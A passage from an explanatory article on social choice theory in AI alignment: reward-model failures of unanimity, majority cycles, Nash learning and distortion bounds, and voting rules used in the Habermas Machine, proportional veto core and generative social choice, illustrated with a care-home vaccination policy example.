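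The guarantee assumes that people's scores for two replies are close whenever the replies are close in the space, so people choose almost at random between near-duplicates. The assumption fails if all annotators reliably prefer the original, perhaps because the copy contains a spelling mistake. If the weight of the original, T, were split equally between the two versions, T would still win 58 per cent of the weighted comparisons, against 50 per cent for M and V.

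The choice of distance also matters. For text, Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent the texts. But "staff must be vaccinated" and "staff must not be vaccinated without consent" share most of their words, and an embedding that placed them close together would lead the method to treat opposite policies as versions of one answer. Each weight measures a share of the whole space, so the weights also depend on what that space includes. As Halpern and colleagues observe, developers using this method don't have to find duplicates, but they must decide which texts count as close.

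In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe Paris and to play three types of annotator, who gave different importance to food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average score, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. With the weighted method, adding them barely changed the averages. The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur, so it doesn't measure how often near-duplicates change the outcome in real training data.

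### When training reverses a unanimous preference

So far, each reply's score could be set independently of the others. A real reward model must also score texts no annotator has seen, so it calculates every score from features the texts share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can violate even unanimity when rewards are linear, meaning that a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features and training chooses the weights.

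Suppose each reply to the care-home question has two features, protection for residents and freedom for staff, measured relative to plain voluntary vaccination. Two-thirds of annotators care only about protection, and the other third care only about freedom. Every annotator compares every pair of replies.

| Reply | Protection | Freedom | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mandate | 50 | −40 | 0.87 |
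| Mandate with exemptions | 10 | −20 | 0.41 |
| Voluntary, with free vaccination at work | 1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Free vaccination at work offers slightly more protection and freedom than the plain voluntary policy, so every annotator prefers it. But the trained Bradley–Terry model scores it lower. The weights that minimize the loss are about 0.0016 per point of protection and −0.0197 per point of freedom, even though no annotator dislikes freedom.

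This happens because two weights have to account for all six comparisons. To rank the two voluntary policies correctly, a point of protection would have to add more to a policy's score than a point of freedom subtracts. The strict mandate would then have to score at least three times as far above the plain voluntary policy as the mandate with exemptions does. But each mandate beats that policy by the same two-to-one majority, so more similar scores fit the data better. The two voluntary policies differ by only one point on each feature, so their scores are almost the same under any moderate weights. Ranking them in the wrong order makes the loss on that comparison only about 1 per cent higher than a tie would. Training therefore fits the large, disputed differences and gets the small, unanimous one wrong. If each policy had its own free score, training could have ranked the two voluntary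 policies correctly without disturbing the rest.

Ge and colleagues' own counterexample has six replies and two groups of annotators. Their theorem covers a wide family of convex loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's. The same methods can also fail to return the majority's ranking even when a linear reward could express it. In the table, two-thirds of annotators agree on a complete ranking, but the trained scores produce a different one.

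Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes violates unanimity. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the replies that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference or changing the positions already filled, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This rule respects unanimity, and it returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and a linear reward can express it. A computer can find the result quickly, but only with every unanimous preference and every majority as input, and developers could only estimate these from samples.

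A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. For degree d, the counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 replies, so it needs more replies as the degree rises. These results keep the features fixed, whereas developers often train a reward model's features too. The results show that failure is possible, but not that it is common in large reward models.

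Hollender and Kraiczy argue that violating a unanimous preference matters more when the voters are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are thousands of annotators. Constitutional AI uses voters of this kind, since a language model compares replies by written principles. Thousands of annotators are rarely unanimous, but three values may often agree that one reply is better than another. A reward model could then prefer a reply that is worse by every value it was trained on.

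Developers may be able to reduce such failures by choosing the comparisons more carefully. In the table, the mandates dominate because they differ from the other replies by so many points. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared replies all have the same size and point in every direction equally often, though the rewards can still violate majority rankings. Real drafts will not be this evenly spread, but developers could select or reweight comparisons to come closer. They could also change the training method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents one that violated unanimity and majority rankings less often than linear Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real data.

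### Cycles in large sets of replies

A single score per reply also cannot represent a majority cycle. How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur, and simple models suggest that they become common as the number of replies grows. If three voters rank three replies independently and every order is equally likely, the chance that no reply beats both others is about 6 per cent. The chance that no reply beats all the others is 11 per cent with four replies, about a third with ten and about three-quarters with a hundred, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. Adding voters raises the chance modestly, to just under 9 per cent for three replies and a very large electorate. These cycles occur at the top of the ranking, so they affect even a system that needs only one winner.

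Real annotators do not rank replies at random. Most would put gibberish last, and on many questions they agree about much more than that. Counting drafts also exaggerates the risk of cycles. If a pool of a hundred drafts contains only three distinct answers and every voter keeps the versions of each answer together, the chance of a cycle between answers is about 6 per cent. There might also be a cycle among wordings of the mandate, but it would not affect the care home's policy. The number of distinct answers on which people's opinions vary independently therefore matters more than the number of drafts, but nobody knows how many such answers there are for a typical contested question.

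### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

If no reply beats all the others, a system can return a lottery over replies instead of a single winner. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average, meaning that when one reply is drawn from each, its expected majority margin is at least zero. The majority margin is the share of people who prefer its reply minus the share who prefer the other.

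In the care-home example, M beats T, T beats V and V beats M, each by a margin of one-third. Let p(M), p(T) and p(V) be the probabilities that the lottery draws each policy. Against V, the lottery gains when it draws T and loses when it draws M, so its expected margin is at least zero only if p(T) ≥ p(M). The corresponding condition is p(V) ≥ p(T) against M and p(M) ≥ p(V) against T. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the maximal lottery draws each policy one-third of the time, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors plays each move one-third of the time.

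A random dictatorship gives the same probabilities here only by coincidence. If 51 per cent of people prefer the mandate to voluntary vaccination and 49 per cent the reverse, a random voter's favourite is voluntary vaccination 49 per cent of the time. The maximal lottery always picks the mandate, because it gives all the probability to any reply that beats every other. Maximal lotteries therefore resolve cycles but do not represent minorities, so they do not make a model pluralistic in the distributional sense.

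They can also exclude compromises. The mandate with generous exemptions, which scored 5 with all three values, loses to each of M, T and V by two to one. It therefore has no chance of selection, even though it is the only one of the four replies without a zero score. Majority margins record how many voters prefer each reply but not how strongly.

If everyone ranks the copy of T just below the original, adding it leaves the lottery unchanged, with a one-third probability on T and none on the copy. If people cannot tell the two versions apart, T's one-third can be split between them in any proportion. Halpern and colleagues point out that a nearly identical copy can affect the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

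Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a language model. Instead of a model that scores one reply, the developer trains a preference model that reads two replies and predicts how many people would prefer the first. Because it judges replies in pairs, it can represent a cycle. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself. Each player writes a reply, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that reply to the opponent's. Training aims for an equilibrium, the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

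max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

For one question with a finite list of replies, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalize both players for moving too far from the original model. A model trained this way could give the same manager conflicting advice, as could any system that samples its answers.

### How much average utility is lost

Pairwise choices reveal who wins but say little about how much people gain. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply, and prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter η measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. If they choose their worst reply over their best only 1 per cent of the time, η is about 4.6. The distortion of a training method is

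the highest achievable average utility ÷ the average utility the method achieves,

for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half the achievable average utility, however people's preferences are distributed.

Some loss is unavoidable. With η at 4.6, suppose 2.3 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for one special reply and 0 for all the others. The remaining people have a utility of 0 for the special reply and 0.01 for each of the others. The special reply wins exactly half of its comparisons, because the few people who strongly favour it balance the many who slightly oppose it. The other replies also tie with each other. A developer with unlimited comparisons, each from a different person, would therefore see only even splits and could not tell which reply was special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other reply. The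 information is lost because the curve σ flattens out, so a person with a hundred times as much at stake shifts the win rate only about 43 times as much.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many replies and each person gives one comparison. For large η this is about η/2. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound, and the proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the curve satisfies

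σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(Lu − ℓv), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

By definition, the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and replies therefore gives 0 ≤ L × (average utility of the Nash policy) − ℓ × (highest average utility). The highest average utility is thus at most L/ℓ times that of the Nash policy, and L/ℓ equals the bound above. When η is 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43 per cent of the achievable average utility.

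Standard Bradley–Terry training does worse. When nothing limits how far training can move the model, it puts all the probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since lowered the upper bound to twice the Nash bound, so the distortion grows in proportion to η. With η at 4.6, the upper bound falls from about 5.5 to 4.7. The paper proves the same upper bound for Copeland's method. Picking a random voter's favourite does much worse, because its distortion grows with the number of replies.

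The gap widens when developers limit how far the model can move from its starting point, as they normally do. Suppose annotators mostly compare replies a and b with a third reply, c, which the majority loves but the original model almost never writes. The majority mildly likes a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves b. The minority's few votes for b against c can outweigh the majority's slightly better opinion of a, so training scores b above a. The limit keeps the model from writing c often, so it mostly writes b, although a has a far higher average utility. In such cases, the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with η. If the developer's choices of the two replies in each pair are correlated rather than independent, the distortion has no upper bound. Nash learning keeps its bound in both cases because its policy competes only with policies that the same limit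 allows.

These bounds describe the worst possible population, and real ones may be far from it, so they don't show that deployed models lose half or more of the achievable utility. In the care-home example, if the values' scores of 10, 6 and 0 are taken as utilities, M, T and V all have the same average, so no method that chooses among them loses any utility. The bounds also assume that the same η applies to everyone and that the model can treat each question separately. The second assumption leaves out the errors that shared features cause, which could make either method worse. The Nash bound is a better guarantee, but it doesn't imply that Nash learning beats standard training on every question. On an ordinary question, both may choose the same reply.

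Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss on real preferences. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and used held-out ratings to calculate utility. For the group that lost most, the best fixed lottery would have given 1.28 times the utility it got with Nash learning. This loss is mild, though choosing between four coffees is much simpler than answering an open-ended question.

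Their own method reduced this figure to 1.08 by giving different answers to different people. It places each user in one or more groups based on what the system knows about them, such as their settings or earlier conversations. With enough comparisons, it guarantees each group the same distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, even when groups overlap. Like other forms of personalization, it doesn't help when one policy has to apply to everyone.

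Low distortion also doesn't show who bears the loss, because it measures only average utility. A reply that harms a few people badly can still have the highest average. One comparison per person is also not enough to tell whether a reply divides people. Halpern and colleagues note that an even split may come from an indifferent population or from one with two strongly opposed halves. They report that, under mild conditions on how preferences depend on the replies' features, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. A developer could then choose to maximize something other than the average, such as the product of people's utilities, which favours replies that benefit everyone. This works only if the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

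## Voting on drafted statements: the Habermas Machine

A system can address disagreements when a question arises, rather than in training, by collecting opinions from the people concerned and holding a vote on statements drafted from those opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind. It is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Arrow's theorem clearly applies to the vote, because each voter ranks a finite list of drafts.

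### From opinions to a group statement

A group of about five people discusses a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A smaller reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
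4. The Schulze rule, a voting method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs steps 2 to 4 four times, which gives four winners.
5. The people rank these four statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. Each person privately criticizes the winning statement. The system then repeats steps 2 to 5 with the criticisms as additional input.
7. Everyone says whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

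Both models were trained on data from earlier groups. The drafting model learned to imitate statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model was trained on participants' rankings using the Bradley–Terry method.

### Results with British participants

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups of six each had a randomly chosen member act as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were not professionals, and the machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether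 the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the earlier one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured the revised statement because they saw it last, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further test. After writing their criticisms, people ranked statements that used them above statements that ignored them.

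The researchers measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position. The gap is 0 for an even split and 100 for a unanimous group. It grew by about eight percentage points on average after deliberation, and in the first set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no change. Views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation rather than anything specific to the AI.

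This measure counts a dissenter who joins the majority as progress. In a group split three to two, one person moving from the minority to the majority widens the gap from 20 to 60 percentage points. The majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds.

The results replicated in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the assembly's groups. Support for making asylum easier to obtain, for example, rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

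### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Schulze rule starts from pairwise majorities. If more people prefer x to y than the reverse, there is a link from x to y, and its strength is the number of people who prefer x. A path is a chain of links, and its strength is that of its weakest link. The rule ranks x above y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x.

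Suppose nine members of the care home's staff vote on a mandate (M), weekly tests (T) and voluntary vaccination (V). Four rank them M, T, V, two rank them T, V, M, and three rank them V, M, T. M beats T by 7–2, T beats V by 6–3, and V beats M by 5–4, so the majorities form a cycle. V's strongest path to M is the direct link, with strength 5, and M's strongest path to V goes through T, with strength 6. The rule therefore ranks M above V, although V won their direct contest. M also ranks above T, with path strengths of 7 to 5, so the mandate wins.

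A draft that beats every other draft wins, because no path leads from another draft back to it. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) notes that the rule also elects a draft that beats or ties with every other.

With the three values as voters, every majority is two to one. Under the Schulze rule, each policy therefore has a path of strength 2 to each of the others, and all three tie. Adding an exact copy of T changes nothing, because the copy has the same links to M and V as the original. Any path from one policy to another must include a link between different policies, and every such link has a strength of 2. The Borda count, by contrast, makes either M or T win once the copy is present. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule because it is resistant to such copies.

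A random tie-break has to draw between policies, because a draw among the four tied texts would select testing half the time. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that a version of the rule with a suitable random tie-break is independent of exact copies.

### Arrow's conditions, one by one

The Schulze rule satisfies unrestricted domain, because it returns a result for any combination of rankings.

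The rule needs a small change to meet the requirement of a group ranking. If x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z, but ties are not transitive. Suppose the copy of T is just below the original in all three values' rankings. The rule then ranks T above the copy, yet both tie with M. Ranking drafts by how many rivals each one beats or ties with on strongest paths removes the inconsistency. Pierczynski and Szufa (2024) define the rule by this score in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*.

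Unanimity holds. If all n voters prefer x to y, the link from x to y has strength n. A path back from y to x could be equally strong only if all voters agreed on every link in it, so every voter would also have to prefer y to x, which is impossible. Non-dictatorship also holds because every ranking has the same weight.

By Arrow's theorem, the rule must therefore violate independence. In the three-way tie, suppose Self-Direction changes its ranking from V, M, T to M, V, T. M now beats both rivals and wins. The group used to tie M and T and now ranks M above T, although no voter has changed how it orders those two.

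The rule does keep a limited form of independence. *The Schulze Method of Voting* shows that if every draft in a set beats every draft outside it, removing an outside draft does not change the order within the set. Adding or removing the mandate with generous exemptions, which loses to M, T and V by two to one, therefore does not affect the tie. Removing a draft that is part of a cycle, however, can change the order of the others in the cycle.

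### The drafting model sets the agenda

Arrow's theorem takes the list of alternatives as given. In the Habermas Machine, a language model writes the list from people's opinions, so each person's opinion affects the result twice, first by shaping the drafts and then by producing that person's ranking of them.

The result of a fair vote can still depend on which policies the drafting model omits. In the care-home case, leaving out any one of the three policies removes the cycle and determines which of the other two wins, even though a majority vote between two drafts satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Unanimity also applies only to statements that the model has drafted. Everyone might prefer free vaccination during working hours to every draft, but that policy cannot win if no draft mentions it.

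How the statements are divided into batches can also affect the outcome. The procedure picks a winner from each batch of 16 and then chooses among the winners. Plott's path independence requires this to give the same result as a single vote on all the statements, and the Schulze rule can violate that requirement. With M, T and V, a single vote would be a tie, but in batches the winner depends on which two are grouped together, just as it depends on the order in a series of pairwise votes.

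In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), some of the system's developers acknowledge that it had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse, beyond preventing the model from proposing exactly the same text twice. They suggest the drafts as a set should reflect the group's majority and minority views in proportion, while individual drafts try out different compromises.

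The evidence on bias in the statements is fairly reassuring, but it concerns averages. The researchers represented opinions and statements as vectors and measured where each fell between "disagree" and "agree". Ninety-six per cent of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These results do not show that the drafts covered every policy members had in mind, because a single scale from "disagree" to "agree" cannot distinguish a cash bonus from weekly tests.

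### Predicted rankings

The first vote uses predicted rankings of the drafts instead of asking people to rank them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) emphasizes that the system infers people's preferences about the drafts from what they have written. The Schulze rule's unanimity guarantee therefore applies only to the predicted rankings. If all five people prefer one draft to another but the reward model predicts the opposite, the rule follows the prediction.

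Equal weights also don't give people equal influence if the model predicts some people's rankings less accurately. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the model may misinterpret people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking for clarification when the model is uncertain.

The second vote offers some protection against the reward model's errors, because people rank the four finalists themselves. A person can reject a finalist that the model wrongly predicted they would like, but cannot recover a draft that the model wrongly eliminated. With 16 drafts in each of four batches, 60 of the 64 drafts never reach the participants.

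The predictions are still useful. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated vote contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The reward model also predicted preferences better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, because it had learned from people's rankings. Current models may predict preferences better, but their general ability doesn't guarantee it.

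### A veto for minorities among unlimited statements

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze rule is the wrong way to find common ground, because it elects any statement that beats all others head-to-head, so a slight majority can override everybody else. They imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority. If voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Independence of clones makes this worse, because the 99 neutral summaries count for no more than one. The finding that minorities have reasonable influence on average does not guarantee that any particular minority is protected.

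Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Each coalition of voters gets a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition of 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement when all its members prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to that statement. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

One cannot count percentages of an unlimited set of texts, so Chooi and colleagues use probabilities. Let D be a distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model for a given prompt. A coalition T of the n voters blocks statement a if there is a set S of statements that every member prefers to a, and

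probability of S under D > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The tolerance ε makes blocking harder. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it, so a lower critical ε means better common ground.

The care-home example shows how much this differs from majority voting. Suppose the drafts include the mandate with generous exemptions (E), and the model writes each of the four policies a quarter of the time.

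| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | M | T | E | V |
| Fairness | T | V | E | M |
| Self-Direction | V | M | E | T |

Fairness is a third of the electorate, so it can block M if it prefers more than two-thirds of the drafts to M. It prefers three-quarters of them, so it blocks M, with a critical ε of 3/4 − 2/3, or about 0.08. Self-Direction blocks T in the same way, and Security blocks V. No coalition can block E. Each value on its own prefers only half of the drafts to E. Two values together would need to prefer more than a third of the drafts, but any two agree on only one better policy, which has a probability of a quarter. E is therefore the only statement in the core, although the Schulze rule ranks it last.

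The result depends heavily on D. If the model writes M half the time, T and V 20 per cent each and E 10 per cent, Fairness can no longer block M, because the other policies together have a probability of only 50 per cent. Security and Self-Direction can now block E, since both prefer M to it. M becomes the only statement in the core. Drafting a policy more often doesn't change the outcome under the Schulze rule, but here it makes the policy harder to block, so a drafting model that leans towards mandates can determine the outcome.

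Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to voters. They suggest using a language model without the later training that may give it political leanings, or drawing voters at random and drafting a statement from each one's perspective. The second option makes the distribution reflect the electorate, but someone must still decide who belongs to it.

### How many drafts the guarantee needs

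For any ε above zero, the model has a probability of at least ε of writing a statement in the core, so the core is never empty. The proof has each of the n voters in turn veto the statements they like least, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. The remaining statements have a total probability of at least ε, and no coalition can block them. With ε at 0.1, about 30 drafts will include at least one core statement 95 per cent of the time. A batch of 16, as in the Habermas Machine, would include one at least 81 per cent of the time.

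Finding out which draft it is takes far more. The proposed algorithm samples a large number of drafts, then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes the draft that this voter likes least, until one is left. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it samples

(8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))]

drafts. With ε at 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, this comes to about 10,800 drafts and almost as many vetoes. The number does not depend on the size of the population, so the method would need no more drafts for a country than for a town.

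No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Suppose a model writes only two statements, one slightly more often than the other, and voters are evenly divided between them. The core then contains only the more frequent statement. Identifying it is like finding out which side of a slightly biased coin comes up more often, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

People cannot pick their least favourite of 10,800 texts. They could compare texts in pairs, but the algorithm would need about 58 million comparisons in this example. In practice, a reward model would have to do most of the ranking, so the guarantee would apply to predicted preferences instead of real ones.

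Much smaller samples worked well in the experiments. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 invented people, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They then applied voting rules to the rankings of only 20 people over 20 statements. The table shows the average critical ε of the winning statements, in percentage points.

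| Rule | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule that finds the core | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.47 |
| Instant run-off | 2.03 | 1.28 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.80 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 3.37 |

The veto rule scored best, as expected, because the measure is derived from the core. The Schulze rule did about ten times worse, but its scores were still small. On abortion, the average coalition that could block its choice would lose that power if the threshold rose by about one percentage point. The objection to the Schulze rule is correct about what the rule guarantees, but these simulations do not show that the rule often picks statements a minority would find intolerable. The Borda count did better than the Schulze rule on every topic, although it lacks protection against copies.

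The researchers also had a language model read the 20 statements and write a new one without a vote, much as the composing models in VISPA and Ethos do. On abortion, its statements had an average critical ε of 0.55 points, better than the Schulze rule's. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the average rose to 23 points, worse than the 18 for a random statement. Describing the voters to the model reduced it to 11. On the other five topics, the model still did better than a random choice. A composing model may therefore find common ground among people whose views resemble those in its training data but do badly with a group whose views differ.

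### Agents that draft and rank for their users

Participants in the Habermas Machine have to spend time writing, ranking and criticizing. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions when it judges that it has enough information. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposals. The Schulze rule picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written. At the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

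In Habermolt, any agent can draft a new statement if it thinks an important position is missing. Agents that took part earlier have not ranked the new statement, so the website places it in the middle of each of their rankings until that agent reconsiders. The new statement then loses to any rival that a majority of these agents rank in their upper half, even if every user would have put the new statement first. Unanimity can therefore fail while these provisional positions remain.

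The agents' opinions may also reflect a language model's habits more than their users' views. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after the user was interviewed on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who agreed to be interviewed may differ from the rest. But if agents tend to write alike, a vote among them will show more agreement than exists among their users.

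Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website had ever corrected their agent by revising an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but many may never have checked.

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements in ten discussions with statements from nine other methods. Two language models judged how well each statement represented each user and how easily a policymaker could act on it. Habermolt's statements were the most representative, but the two judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. A single model that read the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Replacing the Schulze rule with Bradley–Terry scores from the same rankings made little difference, so in this case who wrote the drafts and with what instructions mattered more than the voting rule. No people judged the statements, and the two models disagreed considerably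 about how representative they were.

### Whether deliberation should aim at consensus

Some critics reject the aim of producing agreement, and Zaghouani (2026) reviews several of their arguments in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Volpe argues that optimizing for agreement may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such tools take the politics out of political disputes. On this view, a statement that most of the care-home staff endorse could hide a conflict between residents' safety and a nurse's control over her own body. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI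 should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

The developers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. According to Tessler and colleagues, people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that a statement can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that its purpose is to inform a later vote or negotiation. Revel and Pénigaud likewise want such statements to guide groups without binding them, and compare the statements to a compass that indicates possible directions.

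This reply shows that the method can accommodate disagreement, but its incentives may still discourage it. The reward model predicts endorsement, so a statement that names a conflict wins only if people like it better than one that glosses over the conflict. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. Some people may also prefer a clear statement of their own position to one that everybody can accept, in which case several statements would serve them better than one.

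Zaghouani proposes keeping the drafting step but changing what the system rewards. A draft would gain points for endorsement, for covering the main clusters of opinion and for including minority views, and lose points for omitting important criticisms. It would also have to name unresolved conflicts. To trace whether a participant's opinion shaped a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without that opinion and compare the two versions. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and no draft would count as the group's statement until people had approved it. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real groups, and the weights on these goals would need their own justification.

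For the care home, such a statement might report that staff agree on free vaccination during working hours but disagree about whether vaccination should be compulsory. That would be accurate and useful, but the manager would still have to choose between M, T and V.

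## Writing a slate of statements in proportion to opinion

If no single statement suits the whole staff, a system can write several, each for a different group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this in proportion to opinion. Its guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, whereas the Habermas Machine can only choose among the drafts it has written.

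"Generative Social Choice" first proves what an algorithm achieves if a language model answers certain queries perfectly, then measures how well a real model answers them. The proofs do not depend on any particular model, so a model that answers the queries more accurately brings the results closer to the guarantee.

### Two queries

Let uᵢ(α) be the rating that person i would give statement α. Nobody can list all possible statements or ask people to rate them, so the algorithm uses two queries:

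- The rating query, DISC(i, α), returns uᵢ(α). In practice, a language model predicts it from what person i has written.
- The writing query, GEN(S, r), writes a statement for a group S. Out of all possible statements, it returns the one whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

If r is 1, the query returns a text that one member loves, whatever the others think. If r is the size of the group, it maximizes the lowest rating, as max-min does. For values in between, it has to find r people who could agree and a text they would all rate highly.

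A rating measures how fully a statement expresses a person's whole view of the topic. Each person therefore needs one statement that expresses their view well, and several that they only partly agree with cannot replace it.

### Balanced justified representation

Suppose n people share a slate W of k statements, so that each statement should represent n/k people. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if there is a function ω that matches every person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group S, statement α and rating ϑ meet all of these conditions:

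- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ ϑ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < ϑ for every i in S

Suppose a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate some possible statement at least ϑ. Then at least one member must get a statement they rate at least ϑ. This guarantee is stronger than it sounds because it also applies to every part of the group that is itself large enough. With 100 people and a slate of five statements, any 20 people are enough to deserve one. So if 40 people would all rate some statement at least ϑ, fewer than 20 of them can be left with one they rate lower than ϑ.

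The matching has to be balanced because otherwise one statement could represent any number of people. Suppose eight staff members want a mandate, four want voluntary vaccination, and the slate has one statement for the mandate and two for voluntary vaccination. Everyone agrees with at least one statement, so the slate satisfies an older axiom called justified representation. It fails BJR because each statement can represent only four people. At least four supporters of the mandate are therefore matched to a statement against it, although they are a large enough group to be entitled to a second statement for the mandate.

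Fish and colleagues also considered axioms that add up each person's ratings of the whole slate, but these can favour bland statements. Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent two nurses. It could contain a detailed statement for each nurse, which she rates 3 and the other rates 0, or two vague statements that both nurses rate 2. The vague slate gives each nurse a total of 4, and the detailed one gives her 3. BJR counts only one statement for each nurse, so the detailed slate passes and the vague one fails.

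A stronger axiom would require that no group of n/k people all prefer some other statement to their own. A majority cycle can make this impossible. Suppose two care homes with three nurses each share a slate of three statements, and the nurses in each home have the rankings of Security, Fairness and Self-Direction. One home gets at most one statement about its own policy. Whichever policy that statement recommends, two of the home's three nurses prefer the same alternative, and two nurses are enough to violate the axiom because n/k = 6/3 = 2.

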